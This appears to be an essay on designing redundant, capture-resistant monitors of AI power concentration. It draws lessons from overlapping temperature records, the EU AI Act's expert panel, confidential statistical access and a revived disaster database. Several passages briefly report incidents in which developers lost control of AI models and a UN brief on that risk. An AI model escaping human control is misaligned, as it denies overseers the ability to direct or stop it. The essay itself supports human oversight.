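Legislatures often create overlapping bodies without meaning to provide a backup. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, asks why the US Congress keeps adding programmes that duplicate existing ones. At the time, the federal government had 82 programmes to improve teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. More than a dozen agencies shared responsibility for food safety.

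Doran blames the committees that write most of the laws. Their responsibilities overlap, and each wants to protect its territory. A committee that sets up a job-training programme gains something to oversee and a stronger claim to handle the subject next time. Another committee with a claim to job training has the same incentive to set up its own. Other legislators can't easily merge the two programmes, because committees can block amendments and dominate the negotiations between the House and the Senate. Doran concludes that the system produces overlap "by accident rather than by design".

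He allows for exceptions. For example, Congress deliberately authorised two manufacturers to make engines for the F-35 fighter, although the House of Representatives voted in 2011 to stop funding one of them. He also doesn't claim that committees explain all duplication. A count of programmes can't show how much money Congress wastes, since two programmes with the same goal may help different people.

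The same thing could happen with AI if a commerce committee and a defence committee each created a monitor and both monitors started with computing power. The country would then have two estimates of computing power and perhaps no information about who can give orders to military AI. The accidental overlap could still provide a backup, unless both monitors depended on the same budget or data.

Doran thinks the committee system also has benefits. Legislators become experts in their committee's subject, which improves the information available to Congress, even though the system helps them do favours for constituents and interest groups. His preferred reform would let committees design competing programmes but make it harder for them to get them all put into practice. Applied to monitors, this would mean testing several methods and then paying for only the best one. That would save money, but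 paying for the best two would be safer because one could take over if the other failed.

### Four records of the world's temperature

Climate scientists have successfully maintained overlapping temperature records at a moderate cost, without a single body running them all. Two American agencies, NASA and NOAA, each publish a record of the world's average surface temperature. The UK Met Office produces another with the University of East Anglia, and Berkeley Earth, a Californian non-profit, produces a fourth.

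All four teams combine readings from weather stations on land with measurements of the sea from ships and buoys. Mountains are colder than valleys, so averaging the raw temperatures would give a different answer whenever a station opened or closed. The teams instead calculate how far each place is from its own normal temperature:

anomaly = temperature − average temperature at the same place in a reference period.

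They then average the anomalies over the whole planet. The table shows where each team gets its data and how much warmer it found 2024 to be than the average for 1850–1900.

| Record | Land data | Sea data | Warming by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | NOAA's collection | NOAA's estimates | 1.47°C |
| NOAA | Its own collection | Its own estimates | 1.46°C |
| Met Office and University of East Anglia | The university's collection | The Met Office's estimates | 1.53°C |
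| Berkeley Earth | Its own collection, which includes many NOAA records | Based on the Met Office's estimates | 1.62°C |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 0.16°C. Part of the gap comes from the nineteenth century, when there were few thermometers. The teams agree more closely about recent decades, and all four found that 2024 was the warmest year on record. They never had to agree on a reference period for their regular figures. NASA uses 1951–1980, the Met Office uses 1961–1990 and NOAA uses the whole twentieth century, but anyone can convert figures from one period to another by subtraction.

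The teams do the rest of the work differently. When a station moves or gets a new thermometer, its readings can jump. NOAA compares each station with its neighbours and corrects the jump, while Berkeley Earth splits the record and treats the two parts as separate stations. The teams also fill gaps differently. NASA estimates temperatures up to 1,200 kilometres from a station. Until 2020 the main British record left many empty areas blank, including much of the Arctic, which is warming especially fast, so it showed somewhat less warming than the others. Comparing the records helped researchers see how much the handling of gaps affected the results.

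Berkeley Earth shows that a second opinion can be cheap. The physicist Richard Muller started the project in 2010 because he doubted the existing temperature records. Its first phase cost around $600,000, about a quarter of which came from a foundation linked to the industrialist Charles Koch, who had funded opponents of climate policy. Muller's team nevertheless found that the existing records were right about how much the land had warmed. One of the inquiries into the East Anglia emails took less than two days to reproduce the general temperature trend from public data.

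These checks were cheap because national weather services had already paid for the thermometers. They were also less independent than you would expect from the number of teams. In autumn 2008, NASA used a NOAA file that listed September's readings as October's for many Russian stations. NASA therefore published an October figure that was much too warm, and corrected it after outside readers noticed. Averaging the stations differently could not have removed the error.

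The sea covers about 70% of the planet, and the four records rely on only two sets of sea temperature estimates. Both draw mostly on the same archive of measurements from ships and buoys. Agreement among all four records therefore mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on one team's method, and is much weaker evidence that the original measurements were right.

Different instruments provide better evidence for that. In 2015 NOAA raised its estimate of recent warming, partly because buoys give slightly cooler readings than ships and were replacing them. A congressional committee chairman accused the agency of manipulating the data. Researchers led by Zeke Hausfather of Berkeley Earth then estimated sea temperatures separately from buoys, satellites and floating robots, and all three estimates matched NOAA's new version better than its old one. Chip sales data could similarly be used to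 check satellite estimates of AI computing power.

### Two international assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both summarise research on AI for governments. They show how much two large assessments can overlap even when one tries to avoid it, though neither measures who holds AI power.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI Safety Summit in Britain, 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
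| People | Over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | 40 experts appointed for three years |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable AI | Benefits and risks in seven areas, excluding military AI |
| Support | Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute | UN staff, with contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
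| Publications | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and two updates in 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on loss of control in September |

The British government commissioned the Safety Report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The UN panel came from a separate decision by a much larger group of governments, and neither began as a backup for the other. In its report, the UN panel calls other assessments valuable but limited by their geographical mandate, sector focus or lack of continuity. Any new body has a reason to describe existing ones this way, much like the committees that Doran studied.

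The two projects have tried to divide the work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report partly to complement the UN panel, dropping several subjects that the previous edition covered, such as bias, privacy and environmental damage. The UN panel covers a much wider range, including education, farming and children's rights. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

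But the panel's first brief was about losing control of AI, which already had its own chapter in the Safety Report. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief used the attack on Hugging Face as its main example. The attack happened five months after the 2026 Safety Report came out, so the panel had important new evidence to discuss. Some overlap is therefore useful when monitors publish at different times.

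The projects also share people. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The Safety Report also lists at least three other panel members among its authors, Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran, as well as Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. This overlap makes coordination easier, since Bengio already knows what both projects are doing, but it also makes the two assessments less independent. If a government persuaded the public that Bengio was unreliable, both would lose credibility.

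The monitors also share evidence. The UN panel's report cites the Safety Report for its claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, so a reader who finds the claim in both might mistake it for two separate findings. The UN panel takes its figures on concentration from work by Stanford, the OECD and others. It reports, for instance, that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025. That figure would miss any secret cluster left off the list.

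Together, the two assessments leave large gaps in monitoring AI power. The General Assembly barred the UN panel from covering military AI, and the Safety Report has no chapter on who commands it. Both projects also depend mostly on published research, so they can provide little information about models that companies don't release. A third assessment of the same literature would take up dozens more people's time without filling either gap.

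### What common definitions and a common form would save

Monitors' results would be easier to compare if they used the same definitions. In February 2026 the Safety Report put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. In July the UN panel's figure was over a billion for "conversational AI". Readers can't tell whether the number grew or the second definition is broader.

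Monitors that use different definitions can also disagree about whether an event happened. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the UN panel's brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Another monitor might count only cases in which nobody ever regains control. The panel could then report a loss of control that the other monitor would not, even if they agreed on all the facts.

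Monitors can solve this problem and still keep their own definitions, as the temperature teams do, if they publish enough detail for others to convert the results. For example, a monitor that counts only running chips could also publish the number of chips on order. Publishing the extra detail would probably take fewer meetings than getting every monitor to accept one definition of computing power.

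A common reporting form would save companies the most time. The European Commission has already drafted a template for reporting serious AI incidents, which other monitors could adapt. Suppose five monitors each send 30 companies a questionnaire that takes 200 hours. Answering them all separately takes 30,000 hours. With one common form, and 20 hours of extra questions from each monitor, the total is

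30 × (200 + 5 × 20) = 9,000 hours.

A single monitor would need 6,000, so the common form removes seven eighths of the extra work. The calculation assumes that companies fill in the form truthfully. Asking the same question in different ways can expose a false answer, and a common form weakens that check.

The form would do little to reduce duplicated work or the risk of a leak. Monitors that check the answers against their own evidence would still need separate staff and data. The risk of a leak could even increase, because a thief would find all of a company's answers in one file. Monitors could limit this risk by sharing only the answers that are safe to publish and leaving the most sensitive records with the few people who need them.

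Even if companies complain, the 20 hours of extra questions are worth keeping because they can cover what the common form leaves out.

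## Which mixed designs keep official access without depending on one body?

A government can give a monitor the right to see a company's records, but it can also close the monitor or replace its head. Independent groups are harder to silence but see much less. A mixed design would use the law to obtain the records, then let more than one body analyse them or publish the results.

At least four designs could do this. An official body could collect the data and share them with outside analysts. A lead monitor could work alongside challengers with their own funding. Several countries could each have an official monitor with legal access to the same companies. Or independent monitors could keep copies of the official data and be ready to take over. No country is known to have built any of these to monitor AI power, but parts of all four exist in other fields.

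### An official collector that has to share its data

Statistical offices and central banks already let outsiders analyse confidential records. The US Census Bureau does this at secure research centres, many of them on university campuses. A researcher proposes a project, passes a background check and swears to keep the data secret. Breaking that oath can bring up to five years in prison. The data stay on the bureau's computers, and before the researcher takes any results away, staff check that nobody could use them to identify a person or a business. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, offers similar access to its data on banks and companies.

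For AI, an official body would collect the records it can get only through legal powers, such as records of who uses a company's unreleased models. The law would require it to share them with perhaps three outside groups, which would analyse them separately and publish under their own names. The official body could publish findings too, but it couldn't stop the outside groups from disagreeing.

Giving outside researchers a right to see the official records would make it harder to falsify a conclusion drawn from them. In Argentina, Cavallo suspected that officials were altering only the final inflation figure. Outside researchers with a right to see the price records could have recalculated the figure and exposed the change. A captured collector would have to falsify the records or avoid collecting awkward ones, and the researchers might not notice.

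If the government closed the collector, the analysts could still publish what they had already worked out. But they could not answer new questions if the records had never left the collector's computers. Requiring the records to stay there therefore makes the work easier to shut down, even though it best protects confidentiality.

Ordinary statistical secrecy would cause another problem because there are so few large AI companies. Statistical offices protect businesses by publishing totals, and many withhold a total if one business could use it to estimate another's figure too closely, for example to within 10%. Suppose three developers use 60, 35 and 5 units of computing power. If an analyst publishes the total of 100, the second developer can subtract its own 35 and conclude that the largest uses at most 65, which is within 8.3% of the true figure. An office with a 10% rule would withhold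 even that total, but a monitor of AI power needs to publish the largest developer's own share. The law would therefore have to list the facts that analysts may publish about a named company, which might include its computing power, the date it began using a model internally and the number of people with access.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can order a large online platform or search engine to give approved researchers data on certain risks to society. The researchers must make their results available to the public free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

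Approving researchers and checking their results this way can take months, and a company may not stay at the AI frontier that long. The law could shorten the wait by approving analysts in advance for several years and giving the checkers ten working days to object. Companies might also cooperate less, for example by writing less down once they know outsiders will read it.

### A lead monitor with paid challengers

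A lead monitor would collect the data and publish the official finding. Two or three challengers would receive the same files, gather their own evidence and publish any dissent. The lead monitor would have to reply in public. If a company or the government captured the lead monitor, the challengers could tell the public what it had left out. If the government closed the lead monitor, the challengers would stop receiving files but could continue working from open sources.

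Challengers need money that the lead monitor doesn't control, which can be difficult to arrange. In California, consumer groups that oppose energy companies before the state's utility regulator can claim their costs from those companies, which recover the money from their customers. But the regulator decides afterwards whether a group made a "substantial contribution" to its decision, so the groups depend on the body they may have criticised. A challenger to an AI monitor would be freer to dissent if the legislature gave it a fixed five-year grant in advance.

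The nearest example in AI is the EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office and may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Their strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office, if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

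*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert without the AI Office's permission, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or order corrective measures. If it asks for more details first, the two weeks start when it has them. It can also close the alert without acting. Under the Act's wording on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it doesn't have to.

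The panel cannot compel access itself. If it needs a company's records, the member leading the work must win the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and then persuade the AI Office to ask for them. The AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, only that member and the contributors to the task may see the documents.

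The panel also has little control over what the public learns. Its secretariat, run jointly by the AI Office and the Commission's research centre, must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The regulation doesn't say whether this duty covers alerts, so the public might never hear of an alert that the AI Office closed quietly. The Commission could dismiss a member who revealed confidential information in protest. Members serve two-year terms. The Commission can dismiss them only on certain grounds, such as a conflict of interest, but the regulation doesn't limit its grounds for refusing to renew a term.

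The alerts have hardly been tested yet. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on them from August 2025, during the year before it gained its full powers. The Commission then took ten of those twelve months to appoint the panel. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists the meeting but no alert. The panel also isn't fully separate from the two international assessments of AI, since Yoshua Bengio works on all three.

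Even a bolder panel could cover only part of AI power concentration, because its alerts have to concern a model. The panel might warn about a dangerous internal model, but probably not about an exclusive contract or a company's growing share of computing power.

The panel could challenge the AI Office more effectively if the EU let it publish its alerts, with trade secrets removed, and required the Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert. The EU could also protect minorities on the panel, since 30 members who agree on an alert currently can't issue it if the other 30 refuse. By contrast, each board member of the US National Transportation Safety Board can attach a dissenting statement to an accident report.

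Public dissent would weaken the lead monitor's authority somewhat, and a company could quote a friendly challenger the way governments quote lenient election observers. More people would hold the company's files. Waiting for dissents would also delay findings, unless the lead monitor could publish immediately and add the dissents later.

### Official monitors in several jurisdictions

In 2023 British, European and American competition authorities examined Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and one authority's objection was enough to change the deal. Britain blocked it, the EU approved it with conditions, and the American authority tried to stop it but lost in court. Microsoft then restructured the deal to satisfy the British authority, which approved the new version.

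Monitors of AI power could have overlapping access in a similar way. Each would use its own country's law to collect data from any developer that sold models there, then analyse the data and publish its own findings. If a government captured or closed one monitor, the others could continue, provided they hadn't relied on it for data. Competition authorities often can't show each other a company's confidential documents unless the company agrees. Monitors under the same restriction would each have to ask the company for its documents, which would make them more independent but give the company more work.

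A system with several official bodies can still depend on one of them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes how the EU splits enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office handles general-purpose models, national authorities handle other AI systems in their own countries, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Because each body has its own area, the others couldn't simply take over supervision of the most advanced models if the AI Office stopped working.

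A developer's home government could also obstruct monitoring. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. American pressure on Europe has so far been mainly political. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the EU announced it would fine Google €890 million under its rules for large digital companies. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A monitor might provoke a similar reaction by reporting that an American company had become too powerful, even though it doesn't impose fines.

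Whether companies cooperated would depend heavily on the size of the market. A developer might leave a small country rather than open its records there, but leaving the EU would be much harder. Governments would also worry about spying if foreign officials could read the records of companies that supply their armed forces, so foreign monitors would probably not see secret contracts.

National monitors may also be biased towards their own countries' companies. An American monitor might notice the growing power of Chinese companies sooner than that of American ones, and a Chinese monitor might do the opposite. Together they might cover both countries, but each would have the least access to the companies it was most willing to criticise.

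### Copies of the data and a prepared successor

An independent group can rescue some of an official body's work after that body stops, as happened with the US billion-dollar disaster database. The database covers every American storm, flood, drought or other weather disaster since 1980 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, adjusted for inflation. NOAA, the government's weather and ocean agency, ran the database until it stopped updating it in May 2025.

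The non-profit Climate Central (2025) relaunched the database on 22 October, about five and a half months after NOAA stopped updating it, with the full archive and new figures up to June. The New Republic's *Trump Is Going to Raise Your Insurance Premiums* reported that, when NOAA stopped, the head of the Reinsurance Association of America said the private sector couldn't recreate the database.

Climate Central had hired Adam Smith, who had led the project at NOAA for 15 years. Smith told Bloomberg that he had left NOAA voluntarily after facing pressure to stop the work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Researchers are resurrecting billion-dollar-disaster tool Trump killed*, 2025). He brought the database and the method with him, according to Freedman's *Private sector revives the climate disaster database Trump tried to squash* (2026). The old records had also stayed online, and the method was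 already public.

Smith and Katz (2013), in *US billion-dollar weather and climate disasters*, explain how the method converts insured losses into total losses. In simplified form,

total loss = insured loss ÷ share of the damage that insurance covers.

When insurers lose $600 million in a storm, the total loss is $1 billion if insurance covers 60% of the damage, but $1.2 billion if it covers only 50%. A successor therefore needs the formula, the insurers' figures and a good estimate of the share of damage that insurance covers. Glasser (2025), in *Billion-dollar disaster data returns*, reports that organisations outside the government had lacked access to some of NOAA's data, but that Smith said Climate Central had replicated all the original data sources and partnerships.

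The private database could not replace the government's own data collection. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* lists federal records of disaster aid, crop losses, flood insurance claims and storms among its sources, so it would suffer if federal agencies stopped publishing them. Rick Spinrad, a former head of NOAA, doubted that a non-profit could match what the agency had spent on collecting and analysing the data.

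Outsiders also can't fully check the figures. Climate Central's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the database gives each state's losses only as a range because some of the insurance data are proprietary. Moving the database to a non-profit could not solve this problem. In 2024 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had already complained that users of NOAA's version couldn't trace its estimates to their sources. Insurance industry estimates provide a partial check. NOAA's estimates for 16 of the 28 disasters it counted in 2023 fell within the range of figures from Gallagher Re, Munich Re and Aon, while its estimates for the other 12 were lower than other estimates.

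Climate Central, the new host, has kept publishing regular reports. Its *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) counts 12 billion-dollar disasters in the first half of 2026, costing at least $31.9 billion, though final data on a tropical storm and a drought were not yet available. Climate Central had scheduled an expansion in spring 2026 to cover disasters costing $100 million or more, but it did not appear in that update.

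Some users still prefer an official database. A group of Democratic senators introduced a bill in September 2025 to return the disaster database to NOAA, but the bill had made no progress by late October, according to Grist's *Trump killed a crucial disaster database. This nonprofit just saved it* (2025). Carly Fabian of the campaign group Public Citizen, who had often quoted the database's figures to policymakers, told Grist that the government should collect such data in the long run.

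An official AI monitor could prepare for closure by publishing its methods, giving independent monitors copies of its data and training staff at a chosen successor. The independent monitors would also collect open data of their own. If the official monitor closed, they would not have to depend on a key employee happening to be available, as Climate Central did, and the gap in monitoring might be shorter than the five and a half months in that case.

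The confidential records would be harder to continue. Insurers pay for storm damage whether or not anyone totals the payments, but a company has no duty to keep telling a non-profit who uses its internal models. The successor's records would end when official access ended. They might prove what had happened until then but would soon be out of date.

Copies also increase the risk of a leak, because any group with a full copy could release everything. The monitor could instead encrypt the records and split the key among five groups, so that any three can open them together but two can't.

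The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The monitor hides it in a curve, such as

y = 7 + 2x + x²,

and gives each group one point on the curve: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Many curves of this kind pass through any two of these points, but only one passes through any three. Three groups can therefore work out the curve and find the key, which is the value of y when x is 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

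If each of the five groups independently has a 10% chance of misusing what it holds, the chance that at least three do so, which is the number needed to open the records, is about 0.9%. If each held a full copy, one would be enough, and the chance would be 41%. A government that wanted to keep the records closed would have to stop at least three of the groups. It could do that with a single court order if all five were in its territory, so some should be abroad.

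The groups would need rules for when to open the records. Obvious triggers are the official monitor closing or failing to publish two scheduled reports. A trigger for capture is harder to define. Argentina's captured statistics office kept publishing on time, so neither rule would have applied.

### One developer under six arrangements

To compare the designs, suppose a law requires AI developers to tell an official monitor every month who uses their unreleased models, how much computing power they control and which government contracts they hold. In January the leading developer decides to keep its best model for internal use. By June its share of the world's AI computing power has risen from 20% to 35%. In September the government gives it an exclusive contract to run the benefits system and announces the deal, but keeps the terms secret. In November the government replaces the head of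 the monitor with someone who wants to avoid the subject of AI power.

Everybody can see that the head has changed. The first table shows who sees the earlier steps.

| Arrangement | Internal model | Growing share of computing power | Terms of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single official body | The monitor | The monitor | The monitor |
| Loose network | Nobody, without an invitation or a leak | Several groups, approximately | Nobody, without a leak |
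| Official collector with outside analysts | The collector and the analysts | The collector and the analysts | The collector, and analysts with security clearance |
| Lead monitor with challengers | The lead monitor and the challengers | The lead monitor and the challengers | The lead monitor, and challengers with clearance |
| Monitors in several jurisdictions | The home monitor, and foreign ones whose laws reach the model | All the monitors | The home monitor |
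| Copies and a successor | The monitor; the others hold encrypted copies | The monitor, and the others approximately | The monitor; the others hold copies if the law allows it |

The second table shows who can publish and who must respond. It assumes that the law obliges the government to answer official findings.

| Arrangement | Who can publish before November | Who can publish afterwards | Who must respond |
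|---|---|---|---|
| Single official body | The monitor | The monitor, under its new head | The government |
| Loose network | Every group | Every group | Nobody |
| Official collector with outside analysts | The collector and the analysts | The analysts, using data they already have | The government, to the collector; to the analysts only if the law says so |
| Lead monitor with challengers | The lead monitor and the challengers | The challengers | The government, to official findings; the lead monitor, to dissents |
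| Monitors in several jurisdictions | Each monitor | The foreign monitors | Each government, to its own monitor |
| Copies and a successor | The monitor; the others, using open data | The others, using open data; the successor can use the copies once it has the key | The government, to the monitor; nobody, to the successor |

The single body has the most information, but after November its new head can leave the internal model out of every report. Staff who object can resign or leak the records illegally.

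The groups in the loose network keep publishing but never learn that the model exists. They may not even be sure that the developer's share has grown. If their estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, like Epoch AI's estimates for individual data centres, a share of 20% could appear as 14% to 28% and a share of 35% as 25% to 49%, and these ranges overlap slightly.

Outside analysts with security clearance might discover that the officials who negotiated the contract had also been using the internal model. If reviewers have only ten working days to object to publication, the analysts can publish that finding soon after the new head arrives. But if the new head stops sharing data, the analysts won't know who is added to the list of users in December.

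Challengers can publish a dissent listing what the official report leaves out, and the new head must either answer it or openly break the law. Foreign monitors can keep tracking the developer's computing power and perhaps its internal model, but they don't know the contract's terms, and their governments can't cancel the contract.

The groups with encrypted copies face a harder decision, because the monitor is still open and publishing on time. If they open the records too early, they betray the developer's confidence over what may be a routine change of staff, but if they wait for a year of empty reports, the information will be out of date. They could decide more quickly if the law had listed the head's dismissal without published reasons as a trigger for opening the records.

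### Can a mixed design inherit the weaknesses of both?

A mixed design can be as easy to capture as an official body and as quarrelsome as a network. Suppose an official collector obtains complete, honest records 90% of the time, and one analyst who sees such records spots a real concentration of power 80% of the time. If one body does both jobs, it finds

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

of concentrations. Sharing the records with three independent analysts raises this to

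0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 89.3%.

A fourth analyst adds only about half a percentage point, because nobody can find evidence that the collector failed to obtain. A second, equally reliable collector in another country would help much more. If the two collectors failed independently and the three analysts saw everything they obtained, the total would be

(1 − 0.1²) × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 98.2%.

The second collector would add nothing for a secret contract that it had no right to see.

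The calculation assumes that the analysts stay independent after receiving official data, but they might not. Analysts who need a government's approval to see records have a reason to avoid offending it, just as METR's investigators had a reason to avoid putting off AI developers. If one minister can withdraw every approval, the analysts and challengers are no longer a polycentric network.

A court or a legislative committee could approve the monitors that get official access, for fixed terms that don't all end in the same year. Funders could also keep supporting a few groups that use only open data. These groups would know less about companies' internal models, but their work wouldn't depend on official access.
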